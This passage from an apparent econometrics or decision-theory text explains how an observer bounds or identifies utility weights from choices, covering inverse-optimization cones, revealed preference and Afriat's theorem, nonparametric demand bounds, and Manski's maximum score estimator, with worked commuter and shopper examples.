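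A smooth edge isn't always enough. At the best option on a smooth edge, the slope of utility has to point straight out of the menu. If part of it pointed along the edge, the chooser could do better by sliding that way. At (0.6, 0.8) the direction along the edge is (−0.8, 0.6), so the condition is

−0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ = 0.

Now suppose the observer adds speed squared as a third feature, with weight θ₃. At a speed of 0.6 its slope is 1.2, so the condition becomes

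−0.8(θ₁ + 1.2θ₃) + 0.6θ₂ = 0.

This is one equation with three unknowns, and many directions satisfy it. Seeing the choice again would only produce the same equation. But if the commuter also chooses from a round menu five times as large and picks (3, 4), where the slope of speed squared is 6, the observer gets

−0.8(θ₁ + 6θ₃) + 0.6θ₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₃ = 0, so θ₂/θ₁ is again 4/3. If the commuter had picked relatively less speed on the larger menu, θ₃ would have been negative.

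Ahmadi and colleagues' rank condition covers all such cases. It requires the matrix S to have rank p − 1, where p is the number of weights. S is the sum of ΦᵀPΦ over the observed choices, where Φ is the matrix of the features' slopes at a choice and P is the matrix that removes the part of a vector pointing straight out of the menu. With speed and savings alone, the first round menu gives S a rank of 1, which is enough for two weights. Adding speed squared raises the required rank to 2, which S reaches only with both menus.

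### Menus that shrink the cone

Finite menus can also narrow the cone if they differ enough. Gupta and Zhang prove that the consistent set for several linear menus is the intersection of one cone per menu, so a new menu shrinks the set only if its cone excludes parameters that all the others allow. In their example with three menus, the third cone contains the first, so the third choice doesn't narrow the set.

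Seeing the commuter take Wednesday's express lane wouldn't shrink the cone either, because the choices on Monday and Tuesday already implied it. Thursday's choice between the tunnel and the ferry would shrink the cone, because the commuter prefers the tunnel if θ₂/θ₁ is below 1 and the ferry if it is above 1. Taking the tunnel would leave a cone 26.6 degrees wide, and taking the ferry would leave one 18.4 degrees wide. In general, a choice between two options shrinks the cone only if the observer couldn't have predicted it.

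An observer who can design the menus should therefore offer ones from which the choice is hard to predict. Gupta and Zhang draw a vector at random from the current cone, predict which limits of a proposed menu would bind for it, and choose a menu whose cone is likely to cut the current one. In tests on customer preferences and production costs, this substantially reduced the number of observations they needed.

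With two weights, the ideal menu divides the cone in half. Ten such menus would narrow the commuter's cone from 45 degrees to about 0.04 degrees. But no finite number of finite menus would narrow it to a single direction unless the commuter was exactly indifferent between a chosen option and another on the same menu. If, under the true weights, every chosen option beats the alternatives by a positive margin, a small enough change to the weights in any direction keeps all the margins positive.

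### A sign restriction that leaves one vector

An assumption about signs sometimes gives an inverse problem a unique answer. Ahmadi and colleagues give a small example, which we can restate for a driver who cares about speed and winding roads. Let x₁ be a route's speed and x₂ its amount of winding road, both measured relative to the route the driver took, which therefore scores (0, 0). The driver could not have gone faster, so x₁ ≤ 0. They could have added any amount of winding road without losing speed, but could have removed some only by giving up at least as much speed, so x₂ ≥ x₁.

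The driver could have added winding road without losing speed but didn't, so θ₂ can't be positive. They also didn't give up speed to avoid winding roads, so θ₁ must be at least as large as −θ₂. The consistent cone lies between (1, 0) and (1, −1) and is 45 degrees wide. If the observer requires both weights to be non-negative and sum to one, only (1, 0) remains, and the observer concludes that the driver doesn't care about winding roads.

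The observed choice does not establish that the driver's weights on speed and winding road are (1, 0). Weights of (2, −1) also explain the choice and sum to one, and only the requirement that weights be nonnegative excludes them. If the driver's true weights are (2, −1), an observer who uses (1, 0) will make wrong predictions. For a new route with 1 more point of speed and 3 more points of winding road, the observer predicts a gain of 1, but the driver loses 1.

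We can detect this by solving the problem with and without the restriction. The restriction has no effect in the commuter example, because the choices on the two mornings already imply that both weights are non-negative.

### Predictions shared by the whole cone

Some predictions, like the one about Wednesday's express lane, hold for all weights in the cone. Suppose the commuter chooses between a country lane and a motorway, and the country lane is 5 points worse on speed and 2 points better on savings, a difference of (−5, 2). The commuter prefers the country lane only if −5θ₁ + 2θ₂ is positive, which requires θ₂/θ₁ to exceed 2.5. Every consistent ratio is at most 2, so the commuter will take the motorway.

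Suppose a bus is 4 points worse than a taxi on speed and 5 points better on savings, a difference of (−4, 5). The break-even ratio is now 0.8, which lies inside the cone. With weights (3, 1) the taxi scores 7 points higher, and with weights (1, 2) the bus scores 6 points higher. An app choosing for this commuter needs a rule for picking one weight vector from the cone, such as taking its incenter or circumcenter.

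Researchers in decision analysis have names for these two situations. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls one option necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every compatible value function, and possibly preferred if this holds for at least one. The motorway is necessarily preferred to the lane, while the bus and the taxi are each possibly preferred to the other.

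| First option and second option | Difference | First option wins if θ₂/θ₁ is | Utility difference if weights sum to 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express lane, local road | (7, −1) | below 7 | 1.67 to 5 | express lane |
| Tunnel, ferry | (1, −1) | below 1 | −0.33 to 0.5 | none |
| Country lane, motorway | (−5, 2) | above 2.5 | −3.25 to −0.33 | motorway |
| Bus, taxi | (−4, 5) | above 0.8 | −1.75 to 2 | none |

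How often a prediction is possible depends on the new menus. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, the commuter's cone determines the choice in 75% of menus. But many of these are easy cases where one option is better on both features. If one option is always faster and the other always saves more, the cone determines the choice in only half of the menus.

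### Linear programs for the bounds

With more than two features, a drawing no longer helps, but linear programs can find the same bounds. To compare two options whose features differ by d (first minus second), the observer finds the lowest and highest values of θ·d over all consistent vectors θ whose weights sum to one. If the lowest value is at least zero, the first option is necessarily preferred. If the highest value is negative, the second option is better throughout the cone. If the lowest is negative and the highest is exactly zero, the second option is never worse, but the two may tie. If the lowest is negative and the highest is positive, the choices don't determine which option is better.

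Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024), in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, use two linear programs of this kind for each pair of options. To test whether option a is necessarily preferred to option b, they find the largest ε by which compatible weights can put b ahead of a. If no positive ε is feasible, a is necessarily preferred. For a weighted sum, they require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

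When the signs are unknown, that normalization can wrongly exclude the true weights. If only the direction of the preference matters, the observer can instead require every weight to lie between −1 and 1. The problem is still a linear program, and it needs no assumption about signs because any vector can be scaled down to fit. Allowing the zero vector does no harm here, because the lowest value of θ·d is still negative if some consistent weights favour the second option, and zero if none do.

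A trade-off ratio isn't linear in the weights, but it becomes linear when the weights are rescaled so that its denominator is 1. To bound θ₂/θ₁, the observer sets θ₁ = 1 and finds the lowest and highest θ₂ that satisfy 2 − θ₂ ≥ 0 and −1 + 3θ₂ ≥ 0, which are 1/3 and 2. The same method bounds any ratio (u·θ)/(v·θ), with v·θ set to 1, as long as v·θ is positive for every nonzero θ in the cone. The ratio's bounds don't depend on the normalization, but the size of a utility difference does. With θ₁ = 1, the range for the country lane changes from [−3.25, −0.33] to [−4.33, −1], although the motorway is still the better choice.

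These bounds can be very wide. Corrente and colleagues give an example with four regions scored from 0 to 100 on circular economy, innovation-driven development and smart specialization. The scores are (90, 100, 80), (100, 70, 40), (30, 50, 60) and (20, 40, 40), and the decision-maker ranks the regions in that order. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, any weight on innovation from 0 to 1 is consistent with the ranking. For example, (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both produce it. The weight on circular economy can be anything up to 0.8.

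When the menu is the feasible set of a linear program, the observer can't list every rejected option but can write the weights θ as a combination of the binding constraints' coefficients, with nonnegative multipliers. Chan, Lee and Terekhov's version requires the multipliers to reproduce θ and the observed decision to attain the best possible value. With a norm constraint to exclude θ = 0, finding the weights is a linear program if their signs are known.

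Zheng and colleagues use bounds to test whether an old decision is still good enough. They compute the lowest and highest loss from keeping it, over all the weights that explain why the planner originally chose it. If the highest loss is within the tolerance, the decision can stay, and if the lowest loss exceeds the tolerance, it needs revising. In one example, the original decision was a corner and the tolerance was 0.005. For changes that didn't matter, both losses were 0, although the weights were far from identified. A large harmful change gave a range from 0.084 to 0.335, so the decision needed revising whichever weights were true. A smaller harmful change gave a range from 0 to 0.088, which contains the tolerance, so the test was inconclusive. More data on current conditions would not narrow that range, but seeing the planner choose in a different environment could.

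All these calculations assume that the observer knows the limits of the menu. Buchheim and Duer study linear programs in which both the objective and the right-hand sides of the constraints depend on adjustable parameters. They prove that deciding whether any parameters make a given solution optimal can then be NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard when the constraints are inequalities, because changing the parameters can change which constraints bind at the solution. It remains tractable when the constraints are equations in non-negative variables, because the observer can see from the solution which variables are zero.

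## Revealed-preference bounds when the form of the utility is unknown

The cone describes what an observer can learn when utility is a weighted sum of known features, but if the features are wrong, it may contain only the zero vector. Suppose a shopper spends 6 euros a week on apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2 euros, and the shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 1 kilo of apples and 4 of pears. If utility were θ₁ times the kilos of apples plus θ₂ times the kilos of pears, the shopper would buy a mixture only when both fruits gave the same utility per euro. The first week would require θ₂ = 2θ₁ and the second θ₁ = 2θ₂, so only the zero vector fits both.

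If the observer uses the square roots of the quantities as features, weights of (1, 1) fit both purchases perfectly. But the purchases give no particular reason to choose square roots. Revealed preference theory avoids having to choose features by assuming only that the shopper has some utility function and always wants more of something.

### Revealed preference and GARP

If the shopper buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, then x is directly revealed preferred to y, and the utility of x must be at least as high as that of y. If y is strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought y and used the leftover money to improve on it.

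A chain of such comparisons makes one bundle indirectly revealed preferred to another. Suppose that later, when both fruits cost 1 euro, the shopper spends 5 euros on the bundle (3, 2). The first week's bundle (4, 1) would then also cost 5 euros, so (3, 2) is revealed preferred to (4, 1). In the first week, (5, 0.5) cost 6 euros, so (4, 1) is revealed preferred to (5, 0.5). Therefore (3, 2) is at least as good as (5, 0.5), even though the shopper could not have afforded (5, 0.5) at the later prices, when it cost 5.50 euros.

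The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then y must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to x. The shopper would violate GARP by buying (1, 4) at the first week's prices and (4, 1) at the second week's. Each purchase would cost 9 euros when the other bundle cost only 6, so each bundle would have to be strictly better than the other.

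The actual purchases are the other way round. Each bundle cost 6 euros in the week the shopper bought it and would have cost 9 in the other week. The shopper could not have afforded the other bundle in either week with the 6 euros spent, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds.

### Afriat's theorem and the utilities it constructs

Anyone who maximizes a utility that always increases with more goods satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse for any finite list of purchases. As Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

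1. Some preference relation explains every purchase and is locally non-satiated, which means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

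Here xₜ is the bundle bought in period t and pₜ is the list of prices. The first condition excludes a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, because that shopper would fit any data, just as the zero vector did. The third condition contains the Afriat inequalities. We can read uₜ as the utility of purchase t, and λₜ as a limit on how much utility each extra euro could have added in that period.

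These numbers give a utility function directly. Each purchase t sets a ceiling, uₜ + λₜpₜ·(x − xₜ), on the utility of any bundle x, and U(x) is the lowest of these ceilings. At xₜ, purchase t's own ceiling equals uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that no other ceiling is lower, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle y that was affordable in period t has pₜ·(y − xₜ) ≤ 0, so its ceiling from purchase t is at most uₜ. No affordable bundle therefore has higher utility than the one the shopper bought. U is strictly increasing because prices are positive, and concave because it is the minimum of linear functions.

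The harder part of the proof is finding the numbers, which Dziewulski and colleagues define one purchase at a time. The idea is easiest to see when the revealed preferences contain no cycles at all. The observer can then order the purchases so that none is revealed preferred to an earlier one. Each new purchase gets a u low enough to fit under all the earlier ceilings, and a λ large enough for its own ceiling to clear the earlier purchases. Such a λ always exists because, at the new purchase's prices, every earlier bundle cost more than the shopper spent.

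For the apples and pears, both cost differences are 9 − 6 = 3, so the inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂.

If both λs are 1, u₁ can be anything from 3 below u₂ to 3 above it, so the observer can't tell whether the shopper prefers (4, 1) or (1, 4). This ambiguity goes beyond increasing transformations of utility, which preserve every ranking. The choices also fit utilities that aren't built from ceilings, such as the sum of square roots, which has no kinks.

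The theorem also implies that purchases at fixed prices can't show whether utility is concave. A shopper whose utility is the square of the apples plus the square of the pears spends all 6 euros on whichever fruit is cheaper, and so does a shopper whose utility is apples plus pears. The first prefers 6 kilos of apples to 3 kilos of each fruit, while the second is indifferent. Yet their purchases can be identical at all prices, because the second shopper may also buy only one fruit when both cost the same. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives conditions under which assuming convex preferences, the counterpart of concavity for rankings, still adds no restriction when the observer knows all the best options in each menu, not just one.

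### Forecasting demand at new prices

Now suppose the observer has only the first two purchases. Next week both fruits will cost 1 euro per kilo and the shopper will spend 5 euros. If the shopper buys *a* kilos of apples, the new bundle will be (*a*, 5 − *a*). Without any data, *a* could be anything from 0 to 5.

Both old bundles cost exactly 5 euros at the new prices, so the new bundle will be revealed preferred to each of them. GARP then requires that neither old bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the new one. In other words, the new bundle must have cost at least 6 euros in both earlier weeks:

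a + 2(5 − a) ≥ 6, so a ≤ 4

2a + (5 − a) ≥ 6, so a ≥ 1.

The shopper will therefore buy between 1 and 4 kilos of apples. Every amount in this range keeps the three purchases consistent with GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some utility explains all three. The bounds can't be tighter without more data or assumptions.

The observer can't forecast demand precisely because the old purchases don't settle how much the shopper likes one old bundle relative to the other. To see this in the Afriat utilities, let both λs be 1, and let g be the utility of (4, 1) minus that of (1, 4). On the new budget, the first week's ceiling falls as a rises, and the second week's ceiling rises. The lower of the two is highest where they cross, so the shopper buys a = (5 + g)/2 kilos of apples. A shopper who likes the old bundles equally buys 2.5 kilos. If g is 3, the largest gap the inequalities allow, the shopper buys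 4 kilos, and if g is −3, they buy 1.

This use of revealed preference goes back to Varian (1982), who showed in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* how to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility or demand.

The example is favourable because both old bundles lie exactly on the new budget line. If the shopper had spent 12 euros in each of the first two weeks and bought twice as much of everything, they could not afford either bundle next week. The new purchase would then not be revealed preferred to either, and any amount from 0 to 5 kilos would be consistent. Halving the old purchases also removes the bounds, because the shopper could not have afforded any bundle on the new budget line in the earlier weeks.

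Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, solve this problem by estimating expansion paths, the curves that show how purchases at each set of past prices vary with total spending. From each path, the observer can take the bundle that would cost exactly the new budget at the new prices, even if nobody spent that amount. This gives the tightest bounds that revealed preference allows. The paper uses consumer-level data and lets responses to price changes differ across the income distribution without assuming a formula for them. When the estimated purchases violate revealed preference, it measures how far tastes would have to shift to explain them.

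### Populations with different tastes

Surveys usually record different people in each period. Treating their average purchases as one person's choices is risky, because the average can be inconsistent even when each person's choices are consistent. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, instead assume that each person maximizes some utility and that the mix of tastes in the population stays the same, but they allow tastes to differ in any way.

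Suppose that many shoppers face the same three budgets as before. The crossings between the budget lines cut each line into three pieces. On the new budget, the pieces are less than 1 kilo of apples, between 1 and 4, and more than 4. All bundles in a piece give the same revealed preference information because they are affordable under the same budgets. We can therefore describe a shopper's behaviour by the piece they choose from on each budget. Of the 27 possible combinations, 14 satisfy GARP. The observer doesn't know what share of the population belongs to each of these 14 types, but the shares must reproduce the proportions of shoppers who chose from each piece in the first two weeks.

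In the first week, say, 30% of shoppers buy more than 4 kilos of apples, and in the second, 20% buy more than 4 kilos of pears. In each week, the rest buy between 2 and 4 kilos of the cheaper fruit. Anyone who would buy more than 4 kilos of apples on the new budget could have afforded that bundle in the first week with money to spare. If their choices are consistent, they must have bought something that week that they can't afford on the new budget, so they bought more than 4 kilos of apples. At most 30% of shoppers will therefore buy more than 4 kilos of apples on the new budget. By the same reasoning, at most 20% will buy less than 1 kilo of apples.

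Average demand is highest, at 4.3 kilos, if 30% of people buy 5 kilos and the rest buy 4. It is lowest, at 0.8 kilos, if 20% buy none and the rest buy 1. With more goods and budgets, Kitamura and Stoye compute such limits by linear programming over the shares of the types. They prove that the limits are sharp and that every average between them is possible. The data don't restrict where people's choices fall within a piece, so average demand would have a range even if the share for each piece were known exactly.

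The limits on the share of people who buy at most some amount hold for one amount at a time, so the upper limits for all amounts together may not form a distribution that any population could have. Similarly, forecasts for two new budgets may each be possible separately but not together.

### When more data recover the preference

The bounds don't always close as the observer sees more choices, even with a complete record of demand. In 1977 Mas-Colell published an example, due to Lloyd Shapley, in which two different preferences produce the same demand. Under both preferences, the shopper would trade one good for another at the same rate at every bundle bought. The observer could tell the preferences apart by seeing direct choices between pairs of bundles.

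Mas-Colell found conditions under which purchases do suffice to recover the true preference. Demand must not change arbitrarily fast as income changes, and it must satisfy a condition at the boundary. If the observed budgets are also varied enough, preferences that fit more and more of the purchases converge to the true one, whichever fitting preference the observer picks at each step.

Without such conditions, a preference can fit a huge number of choices and still be badly wrong. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives an example that we can describe with amounts of money from 0 to 1 euro. Someone who always prefers more money chooses between pairs of amounts, all strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of pairs, a continuous utility can fit every choice and still rank 0 above 1. It increases across the tested amounts, but rises steeply as the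 amount falls from the smallest tested one to 0, and falls steeply between the largest tested one and 1. The next few pairs may rule out this utility, but another like it will fit. Only the whole infinite set of comparisons would force a continuous preference to rank 1 at least as high as 0.

They also show that the experimenter's estimates can converge to complete indifference, whatever the person's actual preference. A fitted utility can swing up and down between the tested amounts, and the swings can become more frequent as the tested amounts get closer together. Near any two amounts, the estimate then ranks some pairs in one order and other pairs in the opposite order.

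Assuming that more money is always better rules out all of these utilities. Chambers and colleagues show that this monotonicity makes large finite experiments informative about preferences over lotteries and consumption bundles, among other things. The assumption requires an objective order that everyone accepts, which doesn't exist for lotteries over places at different schools because parents disagree about which school is best.

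In a later version of this work, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert use a broader condition called local strictness. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. This rules out thick regions of indifference. But utilities that swing more and more wildly can each be locally strict and still converge to complete indifference, which isn't locally strict. The set of preferences under consideration must therefore also contain all its limits. With further technical conditions, every preference that fits the choices then converges to the true one. The result holds even though the experimenter sees only one choice from each pair and can't rule out a tie.

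The person may also make mistakes. If they pick the better option more than half the time, the experimenter can choose the preference that disagrees with the fewest recorded choices, and under the paper's conditions this estimate converges to the true preference. Unlike the logit observer, the experimenter doesn't need to know the form of the errors.

Recovering a utility function requires more than recovering the preference it represents. Dividing a utility by 1, 2, 3 and so on preserves every ranking, yet the resulting functions converge to a constant, which represents complete indifference. Fixing the scale does not fully solve the problem. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when a theory gives each preference a unique utility, estimates can fit ever more data and still converge to the wrong function. The paper also gives positive results for choices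 between acts, which are payments that depend on what happens. If an act that pays more in every circumstance is always better, then recovering an expected-utility maximizer's preference also recovers their beliefs and attitude to risk.

### Narrowing wide bounds

A forecast of between 1 and 4 kilos of apples may be too wide to be much use to a grocer. The usual way to narrow it is to assume more about the shape of utility, but each assumption is false for some real shoppers.

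One such assumption is homotheticity, under which a shopper with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything at the same prices. On its own it doesn't narrow the range in the example, because the lower of 1.5(x₁ + 2x₂) and 2x₁ + x₂ is a homothetic utility that fits both purchases and still leads to 4 kilos of apples. Suppose the observer also sees the shopper spend 10 euros on 6 kilos of apples and 4 of pears when both fruits cost 1 euro a kilo. At a budget of 5 euros, GARP alone still allows any amount of apples from 1 to 4 kilos. If the utility is also homothetic and each budget has a single best bundle, the shopper must buy exactly 3 kilos. But homotheticity fixes the share of the budget spent on each good at given prices, so it fails for families that spend a smaller share on food as their income rises.

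A strong enough assumption can make the data irrelevant. If the observer assumes that the shopper treats apples and pears as interchangeable and has a single best bundle, then even without seeing either purchase, the observer can predict that the shopper will buy 2.5 kilos of each.

*Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) studies quasilinear utility, which is the value of the goods plus the money left over. This assumption rules out any effect of extra income on how much of the goods people buy, but it allows welfare to be measured in money, which GARP alone doesn't.

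Data often violate such a model slightly, and then the bounds contradict each other. Suppose a driver buys 10 litres of petrol at 1 euro a litre and 12 litres at 2 euros. The first purchase implies the extra 2 litres are worth at most 2 euros, while the second implies they are worth at least 4. Allen and Rehbeck let each purchase fall short of the best one by up to ε euros. The upper limit becomes 2 + ε and the lower limit 4 − ε, so the smallest ε that works is 1, and the extra petrol is then worth 3 euros. They assume that choices at new prices will have an error of the same size, which they acknowledge is questionable when the new situation is very different from the old one.

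Their application to petrol purchases is encouraging. The smoothed data violated the quasilinear model because demand did not always fall as the price rose, but a small ε was enough to fit the data. The bounds on welfare were narrow for every degree of smoothing they tried, but the usefulness of the bounds on demand depended on the smoothing.

Dropping an assumption doesn't always widen the bounds much. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) bounds demand without requiring that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. It cites several earlier papers in which the bounds hardly narrowed when longer cycles were excluded in addition to contradictions between pairs of purchases.

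Data on what people say they would choose can also narrow the bounds. In an experiment in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), actual choices bounded one average between 0.29 and 0.79. Adding stated choices, with gender as the link between the two datasets, narrowed the range to 0.41–0.74.

Wide bounds may also be enough to make a decision. Suppose it costs the grocer 2 euros to stock apples for our shopper, who will spend between 1 and 4 euros on them. Stocking the apples loses at most 1 euro, while not stocking them forgoes up to 2 euros of profit. A grocer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should stock them.

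The grocer would have to estimate the bounds from a sample. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, calculate each action's largest regret for many plausible values of the estimated quantities, average the results, and choose the action with the smallest average. They prove that treating the estimated bounds as exact can lead to worse decisions. They apply the method to pricing with revealed-preference bounds on demand, and to deciding whether to offer job training to young people in Germany. In the job training application, the method gives a different recommendation for some groups than the estimated bounds alone would.

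## Set identification when unobserved influences affect the choice

Commuters also respond to things an observer can't see, such as a rumour of roadworks or a friend who needs a lift. The logit model assumes the exact form of the distribution of these influences, which is how the sloppy commuter's error rates became two equations with a single solution. In 1975 the economist Charles Manski showed that an observer can learn about the weights while assuming much less.

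### Majorities in place of best choices

Let u be the amount that unobserved influences add to the highway's advantage over the back road on a given Monday. The commuter takes the highway if θ·d₁ + u ≥ 0. Manski's model assumes only that u has a median of zero on every menu, so these influences raise the highway's advantage on half of all Mondays and lower it on the other half.

Suppose θ·d₁ is 1. The commuter then takes the highway whenever u is above −1. That covers the half of Mondays when u is positive and those when it is between −1 and 0, so the commuter takes the highway on more than half of all Mondays. If θ·d₁ were −1, the commuter would take the back road on more than half. The sign of the choice probability minus one half therefore shows which route is better on speed and savings, as the argmax label does. If the commuter takes the highway on most Mondays and the river road on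 most Tuesdays, the observer gets the same two inequalities as before, and θ₂/θ₁ is again between 1/3 and 2.

The size of the majority gives no further information about θ. Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, note that the model lets the distribution of u vary with the observed features. If the commuter takes the highway on 90% of Mondays, the highway may be much better than the back road, or the unobserved influences may be weak on that menu. Multiplying θ by a positive number leaves every majority the same, so the observer can identify θ at best up to scale.

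Predictions also become weaker. The observer can still say that the express lane is better than the local road on Wednesdays, but this now means only that the commuter will take it more than half the time.

The median assumption can fail too. If the highway has better scenery and the observer hasn't recorded it, u has a positive median on Mondays. The commuter might then take the highway on most Mondays even though the back road is better on speed and savings.

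### The maximum score objective

Manski's maximum score estimator looks for the weights that correctly predict the most choices. Let yᵢ be 1 if the commuter took the first option on morning i and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ be the features of the first option minus those of the second. The estimator maximizes

Σ (yᵢ − 1/2) sgn(θ·dᵢ),

where sgn is 1 for zero and positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Each correct prediction adds a half and each wrong one subtracts a half.

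Suppose the commuter takes the highway on 73 of 100 Mondays and the river road on 88 of 100 Tuesdays. Weights of (1, 1) predict both majorities and score 23 + 38 = 61. Weights of (1, 3) predict the back road on Mondays and score −23 + 38 = 15. Every ratio from 1/3 to 2 scores 61, so the estimator returns the whole interval. With unlimited data, the objective becomes the average over the menus of (P − 1/2) sgn(θ·d), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. The same interval maximizes it.

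Komarova (2009), in *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, compares set identification with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points. Both search for weights that define a boundary between the groups, but the support vector machine returns only one of the boundaries that separate them.

### Continuous and discrete features

In 1985 Manski gave conditions under which the majorities determine θ up to scale. As Komarova restates them, the first is that the feature differences don't all lie in a smaller linear subspace. With two features, this means they don't all lie on one line through the origin. The second is that at least one feature with a nonzero weight varies continuously, with positive density almost everywhere on the number line whatever the values of the other features.

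Suppose one route is always 1 point better on savings and s points worse on speed, where s can be any number. If the commuter likes speed, they take the cheaper route on most mornings when s is below θ₂/θ₁, and the other route on most mornings when s is above it. The observer can therefore find the ratio from the value of s at which the majority choice switches. The speed difference has to cover the whole number line because the observer doesn't know in advance where the switch will be.

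Now suppose s can only be a whole number, and the majority choice switches between s = 1 and s = 2. The ratio could be anything in that range, however many mornings the observer watches.

The estimator converges slowly even with a continuous feature. Rosen and Ura cite a 1990 result by Kim and Pollard that its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for logit.

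Komarova works out an example with three weights, the first fixed at 1. The first feature takes whole values from −5 to 5, the second is constant, and the third takes whole values from 0 to 7, which makes 88 combinations. The true second and third weights are 1.25 and −0.5. If the observer knows whether each choice probability is above or below one half, the second weight must be between 1 and 1.6, and the third between −0.6 and about −0.43.

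Finer steps would narrow these ranges. Komarova's formula implies that the range for the third weight is at most 2/7 as wide as the step between values of the first feature. With steps of 1, this upper bound is 0.29, and the actual width is 0.17. With steps of 0.1, the width could be at most 0.03.

But a range can be narrow even when the data don't determine the effect precisely. Komarova also studies whether 753 married women were in the labour force, using their education, experience, age and number of young children. The women have 670 different combinations of these features, so the "majority" for most combinations is one woman's decision, and no weights fit all the majorities. By maximum score, one child under six has the same effect as 5.0 to 5.1 fewer years of education. Minimizing the number of misclassified combinations gives 8.7 to 12.5 years, and minimizing the total size of the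 errors gives about 7.5. These ranges don't overlap. The first and last are narrow because the inequalities contradict each other and only a small set of weights minimizes the violations.

When the range of weights is wide, the observer may be unable to predict the majority choice on a new menu. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* covers this case.

This 2025 paper gives conditions under which making no prediction, or picking one at random, best protects against the worst case.

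### An even split

Suppose the observer also sees that on Thursdays, when the choice is between the ferry and the tunnel, the commuter takes the ferry exactly half the time. Subtracting the tunnel's attributes from the ferry's gives d₃ = (−1, 1). If u sometimes takes very small positive values and sometimes very small negative ones, even a slight overall advantage in speed and savings would lead the commuter to choose one route more than half the time. The even split therefore implies θ·d₃ = 0, so θ₂/θ₁ must be exactly 1.

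Maximum score does not use this. With unlimited data, Thursday contributes (1/2 − 1/2) sgn(θ·d₃) to the objective, which is zero for every θ, so the maximizers are still all the ratios from 1/3 to 2.

In a finite sample, the split is rarely exactly even. If the commuter takes the ferry on 520 of 1,000 Thursdays, the estimator returns the ratios from 1 to 2. If they take it on 480, it returns those from 1/3 up to 1. With more Thursdays, the ferry's share gets closer to one half, but it is still about equally likely to fall slightly above or below, so the estimate never settles on one range.

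*Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) distinguishes two characterizations of a model. An exhaustive characterization uses everything the model implies about observed behaviour: θ·d > 0 when the choice probability is above one half, θ·d < 0 when it is below, and θ·d = 0 when it is equal. A coarse characterization loosens some of these restrictions. Maximum score also allows θ·d = 0 in the first case, which makes little difference, but its allowing any θ in the third case matters a lot. It was designed for continuous features, where a choice probability of exactly one half occurs with probability zero.

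With three or more options, Manski's original 1975 objective can score wrong weights above the true ones when options tie, even with unlimited data. The objective gives weights a higher score for ranking popular options above less popular ones. Suppose a commuter takes two routes 40% of the time each and a third 20% of the time, and the first two are equally good. A simple version of the objective multiplies each route's share by the number of routes it strictly beats, then adds the results. The true weights score 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, because each tied route beats only the third. Weights that put one of the tied routes slightly ahead score 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. Khan and colleagues change the objective so that the order of tied options doesn't affect the score.

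How much an even split reveals depends on the assumptions about u. Suppose the commuter gives a colleague a lift every Thursday, half the time from near the ferry and half the time from near the tunnel. The split is then even whether the commuter prefers speed or savings. Khan and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the distribution of u is continuous and strictly increasing near zero. Rosen and Ura allow it, since they assume only that u is at least zero with probability one half. Komarova treats an even split as showing that the first option is at least as good as the second, so the conclusion depends on which option the observer lists first.

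| Source | What Thursday's even split implies | Ratios that fit all three menus |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | ferry and tunnel are equally good | 1 |
| Komarova, ferry listed first | ferry is at least as good | 1 to 2 |
| Rosen and Ura | nothing | between 1/3 and 2 |

### Random set quantiles

Under the assumptions of Khan and colleagues, the sharp identified set contains only the ratio 1, and the observer can recover it from how the maximum score estimate varies across samples. The estimate is the closed interval from 1/3 to 1 in about half of all large samples and the closed interval from 1 to 2 in the other half. The ratio 1 is the only ratio in both intervals.

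Khan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for choices between two options with discrete features. When some choice probabilities are exactly one half, the estimate converges to a random set, here a random draw from a finite list of regions. Every point in the identified set belongs to all of these regions, again including their boundaries. Any other point belongs to the drawn region with probability at most one half. The observer should therefore keep the points that appear in at least a fraction τ of samples, where 1/2 < τ < 1. Khan and colleagues call the result a random set quantile. Setting τ = 1/2 would fail because it would keep the whole interval from 1/3 to 2.

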